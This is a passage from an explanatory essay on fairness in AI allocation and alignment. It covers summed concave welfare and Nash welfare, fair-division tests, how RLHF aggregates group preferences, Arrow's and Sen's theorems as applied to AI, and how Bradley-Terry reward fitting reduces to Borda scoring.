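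Sen doesn't claim that the sum always treats disabled people this way. The result depends on how the disability affects what they gain from extra income. Suppose the disabled person has to spend a fifth of the pair's total income on equipment, and gets as much from the rest of their money as anyone else would. The plain sum then gives them 60% of the income, which compensates them in full. If the disability instead subtracts a fixed amount of utility at every income, the sum gives both people the same income and makes no allowance for the disability. The sum adds to the disabled person's disadvantage only when the disability reduces what they gain from each dollar, as in Sen's example.

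A defender of the plain sum could multiply the disabled person's utility by a factor large enough to make the sum favor them. Sen answers that the numbers would then reflect somebody's moral weights and no longer describe how much anyone benefits. Almost nobody would object to that kind of utilitarianism, "mainly because it says so little".

Giving f diminishing returns partly meets the objection. The logarithmic rule gives both people the same income, so the disabled person's only disadvantage is the disability itself, but they still end up with half as much utility. They get more income than the other person only if α is above 1. Sen had once proposed an axiom under which the disadvantaged person's claim always wins, but in the lecture he calls it unnecessarily demanding. To reject the plain sum, we only need to give some weight to a person's being worse off.

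### The utilitarian reply

Utilitarians answer that helping the worse-off can be a very poor use of resources. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, imagines a doctor with enough antibiotic for only one of two pneumonia patients, one otherwise healthy and the other with terminal cancer, who would live only a few months longer. A doctor who considered only the worst-off patient would treat the one with cancer, though the drug would do "much more good" for the other. In a second case, society can either teach higher mathematics to someone with exceptional talent and passion for it, or give a severely disabled person training that might at best enable them to tie their shoelaces.

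Harsanyi was arguing against Rawls, so these cases count most against maximin, but they also count to some extent against rules with a finite α. Suppose a treatment could raise one patient's utility from 1 to 1.1 or another's from 10 to 20. Under the logarithmic rule the AI treats the second patient, but at α = 2 it treats the first, who gains only a hundredth as much. Also, no finite α limits how much the AI may take from one person to benefit the rest.

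In *The Equality Objection*, MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell (2023) question the intuition that equality of wellbeing matters in itself. They compare a world where 1,000 people each have a wellbeing of 45 with one where 500 people have 80 and 500 have 20. Many people prefer the equal world, even though its total wellbeing is lower (45,000 against 50,000). The paper suggests that they may be treating wellbeing like money, as Greene and Baron's subjects seemed to. But a unit of wellbeing is by definition worth the same to a person however well off they already are. Under a standard estimate of how income relates to wellbeing, everyone in the equal world has $13,500, while half the people in the unequal world have $10,000 and half have $50,000. MacAskill and his colleagues think the unequal world no longer looks obviously worse when the choice is described in money.

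The square-root rule ranks these two worlds equally, because the average of √80 and √20 is √45. Anyone with an α below 1/2 sides with the utilitarians, as Layard and Oparina's median respondent narrowly does.

The argument from the definition of wellbeing is weaker than it looks, because a unit of wellbeing may be worth the same to each person who receives it without being equally important for an AI to provide. In a footnote, the philosophers allow that one might still give extra weight to the worse-off. They also object that egalitarians must see something good in harming the well-off when nobody benefits. This objection doesn't apply to summed concave welfare, where f always rises, so harming someone when nobody benefits lowers the sum.

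### Tests of fairness that don't compare utilities

So far the argument has relied on knowing that A gets four times as much from computing power as B. Researchers who study fair division usually avoid such comparisons by using tests that each party can apply with its own values. Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019), in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, define the main ones for n parties:

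- A division is *envy-free* if nobody would rather have another party's bundle than their own.
- It is *proportional* if everyone gets at least 1/n of the value that they place on all the goods together.
- It gives everyone their *maximin share* if each party does at least as well as it could by cutting the goods into n bundles and taking whichever bundle the others left.

The maximin share guarantees each party a minimum, judged by that party's own utility. It is largely unrelated to the maximin welfare function, which raises the lowest utility and so has to compare utilities between people. In the computing-power example, maximizing that function gives A and B a utility of 0.8 each, but A would get 3.2 from B's share and so envies B. Only the equal split passes the three tests, and α = 1 is the only value in the table that produces it.

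With several goods, Nash welfare can give both stakeholders more than an equal split of each good would. Suppose there is also a unit of data storage, worth 1 to A and 2 to B, and that utilities add up across the two goods. Suppose too that A and B each have $1 to spend in a market where a unit of either good costs $1. A gets 4 units of utility per dollar from computing power and 1 from storage, so A buys the computing power. B gets 1 from computing power and 2 from storage, so B buys the storage, and both goods sell out. A ends up with 4 and B with 2, whereas halving both goods would have given them 2.5 and 1.5. Neither envies the other, because each could have bought the other's bundle and chose not to.

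The economist Hal Varian proposed this equal-budget market as a fair way to divide goods. Caragiannis and colleagues explain that when the goods are divisible and each party's utility is linear in them, the market's outcomes are exactly the ones that maximize Nash welfare, the product of the parties' utilities. So the AI can maximize that product directly instead of running the market.

Diminishing returns can break this guarantee. When computing power is again the only resource being divided, and A's utility is 4 times its share while B's is the square root of its share, Nash welfare gives A two thirds and B one third, so B envies A. The logarithmic rule equalizes each party's *percentage* gain from a little more computing power, and at equal shares B's percentage gain is smaller because B's returns diminish. If both utilities were proportional to the square root of the share, the split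 would be equal, because the logarithm removes differences in scale between parties but not differences in how their returns diminish.

### Goods that don't divide

Many goods can't be split, and if there is only one such good and two parties want it, one will envy the other. A weaker test, *envy-freeness up to one good* (EF1), allows A to envy B as long as removing a single item from B's bundle would end the envy. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that if each party values a bundle at the sum of its items' values, maximizing Nash welfare always produces an allocation that is efficient and passes this test.

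A numerical case shows why:

1. Suppose A values its own bundle at 5 and B's at 10, and would still envy B whichever single item B lost.
2. Find the item in B's bundle that is worth least to B relative to its worth to A. Say A values it at 3, or three tenths of B's bundle. Because of how we picked the item, B loses at most three tenths of its utility by giving it up.
3. Move the item to A. A's utility rises to 1.6 times what it was, and B's falls to no less than 0.7 times. Since 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12, the product has gone up by at least 12%, so the original division can't have maximized it.

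Spliddit, a nonprofit website that divides goods for its users, adopted the Nash rule in May 2016. Its earlier algorithm found the strictest fairness test it could satisfy and then maximized the sum of welfare. One of four brothers dividing inherited furniture asked why, when three people valued five items equally, the site gave one person three items and the others one each. That division gave everyone their maximin share, and no other division had a higher sum. But the product is larger when two people get two items each and the third gets one (2 × 2 × 1 = 4, compared with 3 × 1 × 1 = 3), so the Nash rule chooses that division, which is presumably what the brother expected.

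The Nash rule doesn't guarantee everyone their full maximin share. In the worst case, it guarantees each party only half of that share when there are three parties and about 28% when there are ten. It did much better in 1,281 real divisions recorded on Spliddit, giving everyone their full maximin share in more than 95% of them and at least three quarters of it in the rest.

The theorem has conditions that matter for an AI. *Compatibility of Fairness and Nash Welfare* (2024) notes that maximizing Nash welfare no longer guarantees EF1 once a bundle can be worth less than the sum of its items, as when returns diminish and a second server adds less than the first. In 2024, nobody knew whether an efficient EF1 division always existed then. Restrictions on who may have what also weaken the result. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, in *Constrained Fair and Efficient Allocations*, study a broad family of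 limits that includes caps on how many items of each type a party may hold. Under these limits, maximizing Nash welfare guarantees only that each party values its own bundle at least half as much as anyone else's with one item removed.

The AI also has to find the exact maximum, which is computationally hard, and training a neural network rarely finds it. An AI that reaches 90% of the highest Nash welfare is close to efficient, but Caragiannis and colleagues warn that a division within a constant factor of the maximum need not satisfy any of their fairness guarantees.

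### The price of fairness

Moving from the plain sum to the equal split cut total utility from 4 to 2.5. The plain sum picks the division with the highest total, so a fair rule can only match or lower that total. Researchers call the ratio of the highest total to the fair rule's total the *price of fairness*. Here it is 1.6 for the Nash rule and 2.5 for maximin.

The gap between the rules' totals grows as the parties become less alike. If A's v is 100 and B's is still 1, maximizing the plain sum produces a total of 100, and maximizing Nash welfare produces 50.5. Maximin gives A about 1% of the computing power, so the total falls to 1.98. With two parties and one divisible good, the Nash rule never loses more than half of the largest possible total, while maximin can lose nearly all of it.

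These values for the price of fairness are meaningful only if we can compare A's utility with B's. If we can't, and instead measure each party's utility as a fraction of what it would get from the whole unit of computing power, every split totals exactly 1 and the price of fairness disappears. A critic who says that the equal split wastes 1.5 units of welfare is therefore assuming that A really does get four times as much utility as B from the same computing power. Sen makes the same assumption when he objects to the plain sum.

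### How language models divide things

A language model has to strike some balance even when nobody tells it which welfare function to use. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models as allocators of work among 12 smaller language models of very different ability. In each of 63 simulations, the allocator assigned 50 mathematics or question-answering tasks, one at a time, and reassigned those that the recipient got wrong. Receiving a task counted as welfare, as though it were a paid job.

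Fairness was 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so it was 1 when every recipient got the same number of tasks. Efficiency was the number of correct answers relative to their cost, and longer answers cost more. The overall score was fairness multiplied by efficiency. The researchers also scored some simple rules for comparison.

| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
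|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| One of the most efficient recipients so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best language model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High, the worst language model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

Both one-line rules beat every model, and picking recipients at random beat 15 of the 20. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian leaning, which seems too generous. A good utilitarian allocator would have accepted inequality in exchange for a lot of output, but the models mostly produced inequality without that output. No model's efficiency reached 70, while the rule that favored efficient recipients got 122.

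This may be partly because each model saw only the three most recent turns, while the simple rules used running totals. Several high-ranked chatbots also relied too much on the ability ratings they received at the start and too little on how recipients then performed.

The balance between fairness and efficiency was easy to shift. Promising the allocator a reward for equal distributions raised average fairness across the ten models by 0.08 and lowered average efficiency by 7.28. Threatening a penalty for inequality had nearly the same effect. Making DeepSeek-V3 explain each choice in one short sentence lowered its fairness from 0.59 to 0.45. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may well allocate better, but a developer who doesn't specify α shouldn't expect the model to use a stable value of its own.

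### Training one model for several groups

Developers can instead build the balance into training. When groups of people disagree about what a model should say, RLHF needs a way to combine their rewards. *MaxMin-RLHF*, by Chakraborty and colleagues in 2024, took the maximin approach: it learned a separate reward model for each group and, at each step, trained the language model on the reward of whichever group was doing worst. In the same year, Park and colleagues proposed an adjustable rule,

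(1/k) log[(1/N) Σ exp(k rᵢ)]

where rᵢ is the reward from group i and N is the number of groups. As k goes to minus infinity the result approaches the lowest reward, at k = 0 it is the average, and as k goes to plus infinity it approaches the highest. With a negative k, the rule ranks outcomes as a sum of concave functions does, though the curve is exponential and lies outside the α family.

More recent work adjusts the balance during training. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF*, trained Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to match how people in different countries answered 2,554 questions from Pew surveys. Each country was one group, which scored the model's answers locally and sent only the scores to a central server. This arrangement is called *federated* learning. They compared four ways to combine the scores: the average,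 the minimum, the maximum and an adaptive rule that gives more weight to groups whose past scores were low.

The paper reports that the adaptive rule did the most for the worst-served group, but its results are mixed. When the model had to rank the possible answers and was trained on a score for placing them correctly, the worst-served country got 0.47 under plain averaging and 0.45 under the adaptive rule. The text gives 0.61 as that country's result under the adaptive rule, but the results table lists 0.61 as the average over all countries. The paper also says that the survey data may make agreement between groups relatively easy.

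A follow-up paper, *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026), used three small models and added a second survey, of American demographic groups. A group whose past score is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight. For any fixed set of weights, the formula is slightly convex, so a single training step doesn't maximize a concave sum. But the weights keep shifting towards groups that have fallen behind, much as the slope of a concave f gives more weight to lower scores. Over many steps, the method should therefore act roughly like maximizing the sum of f applied to each group's average score.

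The headline result is that the method improved the worst group's score by up to 28% compared with averaging. This comes from Gemma on the ranking task with the international survey:

| Training | Worst country's score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 0.434 | 0.461 |
| Fine-tuning only, on the most common answers | 0.329 | 0.339 |
| Average of the groups' rewards | 0.359 | 0.469 |
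| Lowest group's reward | 0.420 | 0.475 |
| Adaptive weights | 0.461 | 0.511 |

All three kinds of reward training started from the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning had trained Gemma to give the most common answer to each question across all the groups, which cut the lowest country score from 0.434 to 0.329. Averaging raised the average score by 0.130 but the lowest score by only 0.030, so other countries got most of the benefit. The adaptive method raised the lowest score by 0.132, but most of that made up for the loss from fine-tuning, and the result was only 6% higher than the original model's lowest score.

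The rest of the table is harder to explain as a trade-off between welfare functions. The adaptive method gave the lowest-scoring country a better score than training on the lowest reward did, and it gave a better average than training on the average did, though each of those methods should have been best at its own objective. The most likely explanation is that the other two runs stopped well short of their maximum. One possible reason, according to Srewa and colleagues, is that training on the lowest reward discards the feedback from every other group and can stall. On the American survey, however, when the smallest model had to predict how opinions were distributed, training on the lowest reward gave a higher average score than the adaptive method, 0.823 against 0.780.

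Sen's problem doesn't arise in either of the two federated studies, because each training run scores every group by the same formula, based on how closely the model matches the group's predicted opinions. No group can get four times as much from the same improvement, the way A does. A country whose people feel strongly about a question therefore gets no more say over the answer than one whose people barely care.

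## Does Arrow's theorem rule out a fair AI for many parties?

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet five conditions that each look reasonable. The theorem covers only methods that use rankings, so it doesn't apply to an AI that maximizes a sum of utilities, although some researchers have concluded from it that no AI can serve many parties fairly. To add utilities, however, somebody must decide how one party's utilities compare with another's, and that decision can determine who wins.

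### The theorem

Suppose Britain, Japan and Germany must choose between three alignment targets for a shared AI, and rank them like this:

- Britain: P, Q, R
- Japan: Q, R, P
- Germany: R, P, Q

Britain and Germany prefer P to Q, Britain and Japan prefer Q to R, and Japan and Germany prefer R to P. Whichever target the AI adopts, two of the three states would rather have a different one. If the states vote on two targets and then put the winner against the third, the order of the votes determines which target is chosen. R wins if they start with P against Q, P wins if they start with Q against R, and Q wins if they start with R against P.

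The Marquis de Condorcet discovered such cycles in the eighteenth century. Arrow asked whether any other rule could do better than majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists his conditions in their modern form:

1. The rule works for every combination of rankings that people might have.
2. It puts the options in order from best to worst, perhaps with ties but never in a cycle.
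3. If everybody prefers one option to another, the rule ranks it higher.
4. Nobody is a dictator, meaning someone whose preferences always prevail whatever the others want.
5. The order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two. Arrow called this *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

Majority voting can't meet the first two conditions together. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule meets all five.

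The proof is short when there are two parties. Suppose A prefers X to Y, B prefers Y to X, and the rule ranks X above Y. Now add a third option, Z, and suppose A ranks the options X, Y, Z from best to worst, while B ranks them Y, Z, X.

1. The rule must again put X above Y, because A and B rank those two as before and independence excludes everything else.
2. It must put Y above Z, because both parties do.
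3. It must therefore put X above Z, although B prefers Z to X. By independence, A wins whenever the two disagree about X and Z in this way.

Similar steps with other rankings show that A's preference decides every pair of options, so A is a dictator. Declaring X and Y tied doesn't prevent this, because X still ranks above Z in the third step, and A's victory there extends to the other pairs in the same way.

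### Why a sum of utilities escapes

Arrow restricted his rules to rankings because he believed that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Suppose he was wrong, and we can measure the three states' utilities on one scale. The numbers below give the same rankings as before.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Germany | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Sum | 15 | 18 | 10 |
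| Product | 45 | 126 | 18 |

Q has both the higher sum and the higher product. Britain and Germany prefer P, but they would gain only 2 and 3 from switching to it, while Japan would lose 8. A cycle is impossible because each target has a single score. The sum also meets Arrow's other conditions, once we restate them for utilities. It works for any utilities, it ranks one target above another whenever every party does, no party is a dictator, and the ranking of P and Q depends only on their own utilities.

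The sum takes account of how strongly people feel, but Sen proved in 1970 that this alone isn't enough to escape Arrow's impossibility. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) explains that the impossibility stands if nobody can compare utilities between people. It disappears if we can compare even just people's levels of utility, without knowing the size of anyone's gains.

Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, explains why intensities alone don't help. With a person's own intensities, we can compare the gaps between options. Britain, for example, loses three times as much going from Q to R as from P to Q. But that comparison involves three options, and independence requires the rule to rank any two options using only information about those two. If Britain's scale has no fixed unit or zero, its scores of 9 for P and 7 for Q could just as well be 100 and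 0, so they show only that it prefers P. The rule can therefore use only rankings, and Arrow's proof applies.

The product avoids this problem with less information than the sum needs. If zero stands for Britain's welfare without the treaty, P gives Britain 9/7 as much benefit as Q does. This ratio stays the same if we change Britain's units, so the product can use it without comparing Britain's gains with Japan's. The zero works like a third option always available for comparison.

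### What each welfare function needs

Each welfare function ignores some changes to the utilities and responds to others. Whatever it responds to, somebody has to fix.

| Welfare function | Changes that never affect its ranking | What somebody has to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum (α = 0) | Multiplying everyone's utilities by one positive number, or adding a different constant for each party | A common unit |
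| Product (α = 1) | Multiplying each party's utilities by its own positive number | A zero for each party |
| Other sums in the α family | Multiplying everyone's utilities by one positive number | A common unit and a zero for each party |
| Lowest utility (α = ∞) | Applying one increasing function to everyone's utilities | Comparable levels |

Suppose option X gives A and B utilities of (3, 1), and option Y gives them (1, 2). Here is what each rule picks, with the winning score first:

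| Utilities | Plain sum | Product | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | X (4 to 3) | X (3 to 2) | X (2.73 to 2.41) |
| B's multiplied by 10 | Y (21 to 13) | X (30 to 20) | Y (5.47 to 4.89) |
| 10 added to A's | X (14 to 13) | Y (22 to 13) | Y (4.73 to 4.61) |

The rows differ only in how we write down the utilities. The square-root rule is the most sensitive of the three to this, since either change reverses its choice.

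An example from Roberts shows why a rule needs a zero if it is to give more weight to inequality as the gap widens. Suppose we can compare both levels and gains in welfare between A and B, but welfare has no meaningful zero, and the AI is indifferent between (10, 10) and (8, 14). It must then also be indifferent between (10, 10) and (9, 12), and between (10, 10) and (6, 18), because the changes from (10, 10) differ only in scale. For every unit that one party loses, the other must gain two, however unequal they already are. If the AI instead maximizes the product of their welfare, the required gain per unit lost rises as the gap widens. Starting from (10, 10), a loss of 2 for one party requires a gain of 2.5 for the other, and a loss of 4 requires a gain of about 6.7.

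### Who fixes the scales

Summing utilities avoids Arrow's theorem, but doesn't settle who chooses the scales, zeros and weights. Roberts explains that if utilities share a common unit but are not otherwise comparable, the rules that meet Arrow's conditions are the weighted sums, with any weights. Requiring the AI to treat everyone alike makes the weights equal. But multiplying one party's utilities by ten has the same effect as giving that party ten times the weight, so "equal weights" has no definite meaning until someone has chosen the units.

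A common proposal is to rescale each party's utilities so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1. This spares the designer from judging who feels more strongly, but it makes the result depend on which options are on the list. Suppose we add a third option to X and Y, worth −17 to A and 0 to B. On the new scales, X scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and Y scores 0.9 + 1 = 1.9, so the AI picks Y. If the third option is instead worth 0 to A and −8 to B, X scores 1.9 and Y scores 1.33, so the AI picks X. Adding an option that is terrible for one party shrinks the measured difference between X and Y for that party. Whoever draws up the list can therefore decide the outcome by adding an option that nobody would choose. The proposal gives up independence, and when there are only two options it reduces to a majority vote.

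It also gives a state that hardly cares about the choice as much influence as one whose survival depends on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related objection from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Under equal ranges, someone content with cheap food counts as no better off, at their best, than someone whom only caviar will satisfy, which isn't obviously fair. The entry also suggests that comparing resources or basic abilities is less morally problematic. An AI could compare computing power easily enough, but it would then be tracking what the parties have, and two states with equal computing power may want very different things done with it.

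Some researchers infer the unit from people's choices. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard model in which people choose more consistently when the gap in utility is bigger. Someone who picks one answer over another 73% of the time has a utility gap of 1, and someone who picks it 95% of the time has a gap of 2.9. The AI then maximizes a weighted sum of these utilities. With equal weights, the second person counts for almost three times as much as the first, even if the first has more at stake and finds the question hard. Different weights could correct this, but the paper takes the weights as given. It also sets each person's zero at the welfare they would get if the AI picked between answers at random. The plain sum doesn't need this zero, but it matters for the limits on harm that the paper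 adds later.

Another approach is to ask people for grades such as "good", "acceptable" and "terrible". If the number of people is odd and at least three, ranking options by their median grade meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. Late in life, Arrow acknowledged that his framework had left out this possibility. But the method assumes that everyone means the same thing by "good". If people's standards can differ widely, an impossibility result much like Arrow's applies. The median also doesn't reflect how badly the minority fares. If two of the three states call a target good, its median grade is "good" whether the third calls it acceptable or terrible.

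Often a rough comparison of welfare is enough. Sen points out that we can be confident the Emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, even without an exact scale for anyone's welfare. A rough comparison can also settle the choice between X and Y. If one unit of B's utility is worth k units of A's, X scores 3 + k and Y scores 1 + 2k, so X has the higher total whenever k is below 2. Two states that disagree about whether k is 0.5 or 1.5 can still agree on X.

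### Mishra's argument against one AI for everyone

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF. The people who give feedback rank the model's possible outputs, and the developer needs a voting rule to combine their rankings. Since no rule meets all of Arrow's conditions, Mishra concludes that no voting protocol can align one AI with everybody while respecting democratic norms. Mishra therefore recommends that developers disclose their voting rules and build models for particular groups of users.

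The argument assumes that the developer uses only rankings. Mishra's model gives each person a numerical reward function but keeps only the order of the outputs. If the developer could compare those rewards between people, the impossibility result would no longer apply. Whether people's comparisons of outputs contain enough information to make that possible is a separate problem.

Mishra also describes democratic norms as treating everyone equally, which Arrow's theorem doesn't forbid. Majority voting treats everyone equally but fails because it can produce a cycle. Mishra's example of a ranked vote is such a cycle. Of the people giving feedback, 30% rank three outputs 1, 2, 3; 45% rank them 2, 3, 1; and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. According to the paper, majority rule chooses the second output, but 55% prefer the first to the second, 75% prefer the second to the third, and 70% prefer the third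 to the first.

Independence is the other premise that a developer can reject. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, think that anyone who combines rankings should weaken it, because the alternatives are dictators, small ruling groups or individual vetoes. This leaves many rules to choose from, and they can disagree. In one example with 23 voters and three options, each of three well-known rules picks a different winner:

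- The *Borda count* gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place.
- *Instant runoff* eliminates the option with the fewest first places and then compares the other two.
- *Ranked pairs* breaks a majority cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority.

So Mishra is right that a developer's choice of voting rule matters and that users should know which rule was chosen. But having to choose among many acceptable rules is a different problem from having none. *Representative Social Choice* (2024), which studies how to combine a population's preferences using a limited sample, also treats impossibility results as trade-offs for designers to manage.

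Some violations of independence do more harm than others. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a group in which 52% prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, the 52% split evenly between them and the Indian restaurant wins with 48% of first choices. A chatbot often produces several nearly identical answers, so a developer would want a voting rule whose result doesn't change when duplicates are added.

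The same paper suggests replacing rankings with ratings. A model would predict how each kind of person would rate an answer, and a welfare function would combine the predictions. Summed concave welfare could serve as that function. But a 0 to 10 scale gives everyone the same range, a choice the developer would have to defend.

Mishra's proposal to build models for particular groups doesn't avoid Arrow's theorem either, because the theorem applies to any group of two or more people with three or more options. Smaller groups help only if their members agree more. Conitzer and colleagues also see a case for building several AIs, but warn that AIs with different goals may come into conflict. Avoiding that conflict is one reason for states to share an AI.

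### Sen's liberal paradox

Mishra's second argument uses a theorem that Sen published in 1970. If people may have any preferences and a rule must never produce a cycle, the rule cannot always respect unanimous preferences and also let at least two people each decide some private matter for themselves.

Sen's example concerns two people, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it. Prude's first choice is for nobody to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for Lewd to read it. If Lewd decides what Lewd reads, Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it. If Prude decides what Prude reads, nobody reading it ranks above Prude reading it. But both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the ranking forms a cycle.

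Mishra replaces the book with three statements that a chatbot could make about a political party: (1) it is fascist, (2) it isn't fascist, or (3) its agenda is complicated. The first person ranks these 3, 1, 2 and the second ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra lets the second person's preferences decide both private matters, which puts the statements in the order 2, 3, 1. There is no paradox here, because that order respects the only preference the two people share, which is for statement 3 over statement 1.

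Sen's theorem is sound, but it doesn't support Mishra's conclusion that an AI can't respect everyone's private preferences. An AI could let Lewd and Prude each decide whether to read the book. Lewd would then read it and Prude wouldn't. Both would prefer that Prude read it instead of Lewd, but only because each has wishes about what the other reads. The AI can therefore respect both people's private choices if it sometimes overrides a unanimous preference of this kind.

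An AI that maximizes summed welfare can't do that, because it always respects unanimous preferences. Suppose each person's first choice is worth 3, their second 2 and their third 1. The sum is then 5 if Prude reads the book, 4 if nobody does and 3 if Lewd does, so the AI gives the book to Prude, who would rather nobody read it. With different numbers, the AI might let nobody read it, but it would never give it to Lewd, because both people prefer that Prude read it. Comparing utilities between people therefore solves Arrow's problem but not Sen's. The designer could leave people's wishes about each other's private lives out of their utilities, or could forbid the AI to violate rights even when doing so would increase the sum.

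### Following only what people agree on

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, accept that Arrow's theorem generally prevents society from ranking every option, but deny that an AI needs such a ranking. People may agree that one option is better than two others and still disagree about which of those two is better. Korinek and Balwit call an AI socially aligned if it never acts against what people generally agree on. Rights are one way to record such agreement, because they protect certain things and leave the rest open.

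This seems a sensible minimum, and it would forbid much harm. But it helps little with dividing things among stakeholders, because they disagree about who should get what. Unanimity can't rank the earlier plans for A and B, worth (10, 1), (7, 3) and (4, 4), because all three are efficient. Korinek and Balwit also observe that larger groups tend to agree on less.

They suggest accepting near-universal agreement as well, so that a small minority can't block everything. But this can bring cycles back. Suppose ten groups of equal size rank ten options arranged in a circle, each starting at a different option and going round in the same direction. Then 90% of people prefer each option to the next one, all the way round, so an AI that acted on every 90% majority would have no best option.

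### When the AI's choices affect who exists

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, sets Arrow's theorem aside because an AI may be able to compare people's utilities. He then turns to decisions that affect which people will exist, which raise a problem that such comparisons don't solve. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that any complete ranking of populations violates at least one of six strong moral intuitions.

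The plain sum ranks 100,000 people with a utility of 1 above 1,000 people with a utility of 80 (100,000 against 80,000). Many people find it repugnant to prefer a vast number of lives barely worth living to a smaller number of much better ones. Summing the square roots of utilities widens the gap to 100,000 against about 8,900. The sum of logarithms ranks the smaller population higher, but multiplying everyone's utility by 10, which only changes the units, reverses the ranking. The logarithmic ranking is independent of the units only when the same people exist whatever the AI does.

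Korinek and Balwit cite Eckersley for the claim that adding up utilities may lead to an outcome that is worse for some people and better for nobody. The earlier proof of efficiency shows that this cannot happen when the list of stakeholders is fixed and every weight is positive.

Eckersley proposes leaving some comparisons open, or giving the AI only a degree of confidence in them. The intuitions conflict because together they form a cycle, in which each population must be better than the next. The AI must be unsure about at least two of the comparisons, because if only one were open, the others would settle it. Eckersley considers having the AI ask a human, do nothing or choose at random when it is unsure, and finds none of these ideal.

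## Can an AI learn summed welfare from people's comparisons?

The earlier tables listed each party's utilities, but a developer who trains a language model has to infer them, usually from people's choices between pairs of answers. Even if everyone chooses honestly and the developer collects unlimited data, the standard method doesn't maximize the sum of utilities, and in many cases no method could.

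### From choices to a reward

RLHF usually relies on the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each answer a reward r and sets the probability that a person picks answer a over answer b at

σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

An option has a 50% chance of being chosen over another with the same reward, and a 99.3% chance if its reward is 5 higher. The developer fits the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. If everyone had the same utilities and chose with this kind of noise, the fitted rewards would match those utilities, apart from an added constant.

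When people disagree, the fit has to compromise, and it does so in the same way as an old voting rule. An answer's *Borda score* is the share of comparisons it wins against answers drawn at random from the pool that people compare. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this field, give the theorem: with unlimited comparisons, and a separate reward for each answer, the fitted rewards rank answers exactly by Borda score. The proof has three steps:

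1. Raising an answer's reward improves the fit if the model predicts too few wins for it, and worsens the fit if the model predicts too many. At the best fit, the predicted win rate therefore equals the actual one, which is the Borda score.
2. The predicted win rate of an answer with reward t is the average of σ(t − r(z)) over the answers z in the pool. This is the same function of t for every answer, and it always rises with t.
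3. So the answer with the higher reward also has the higher Borda score.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the equation in the first step in 1929, in a paper on scoring tournaments.

### When comparisons carry intensity

A Borda score counts how often an answer wins comparisons, so a strong preference affects it more than a weak one only if it makes a person choose more consistently. Suppose 60 people prefer answer a to answer b by 5 units of utility each, and 40 people prefer b by 50 each. Summed welfare is higher with b, because the 40 gain 2,000 units and the 60 lose 300. But the 60 choose answer a 99.3% of the time and the 40 almost never do, so a wins about 60% of comparisons and gets the higher reward.

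If both gaps are 50 times smaller, the sum still favors b by the same ratio. The reward now favors b too, because the 60 pick a only 52.5% of the time and the 40 pick it 26.9% of the time.

| Majority's gap | Minority's gap | a's win rate | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 42% | b |
| 1 | 10 | 44% | b |
| 1.61 | 16.1 | 50% | neither |
| 5 | 50 | 60% | a |

For small gaps, σ is almost a straight line with a slope of 1/4, so a's win rate is roughly one half plus a quarter of the average gap. Comparing win rates is then nearly the same as comparing sums of utilities. For large gaps, σ is flat, so a gap of 5 has almost the same effect as a gap of 50, and comparing win rates amounts to counting how many people prefer each option. Comparisons therefore reflect how strongly people prefer an option when they often waver, but not when they are sure of what they want.

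Even in the favorable case, the AI treats someone who is decisive by temperament as having a lot at stake. The same happens in the model of Wojtowicz and colleagues.

More data of the same kind wouldn't help. If all 100 people preferred a by 0.39 units, a would win 59.6% of comparisons, just as it does when 40 people prefer b by 50. Yet a is better by 39 units in total in the first population, and b is better by 1,700 in the second. Halpern and colleagues explain that such pairs of populations always exist unless the probability of a choice is a linear function of the welfare gap between the options. They also report that many prominent AI developers reduce each comparison to a majority vote before fitting the reward, which treats the split as noise and discards any information in the split about how strong people's preferences are.

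### Bland answers and the choice of rivals

With three or more answers, the Borda score can favor one that nobody much likes. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, imagine three equally common types of reader:

| | Short summary | Medium summary | Long summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
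| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Win rate against the medium summary | 49.7% | – | 49.7% |

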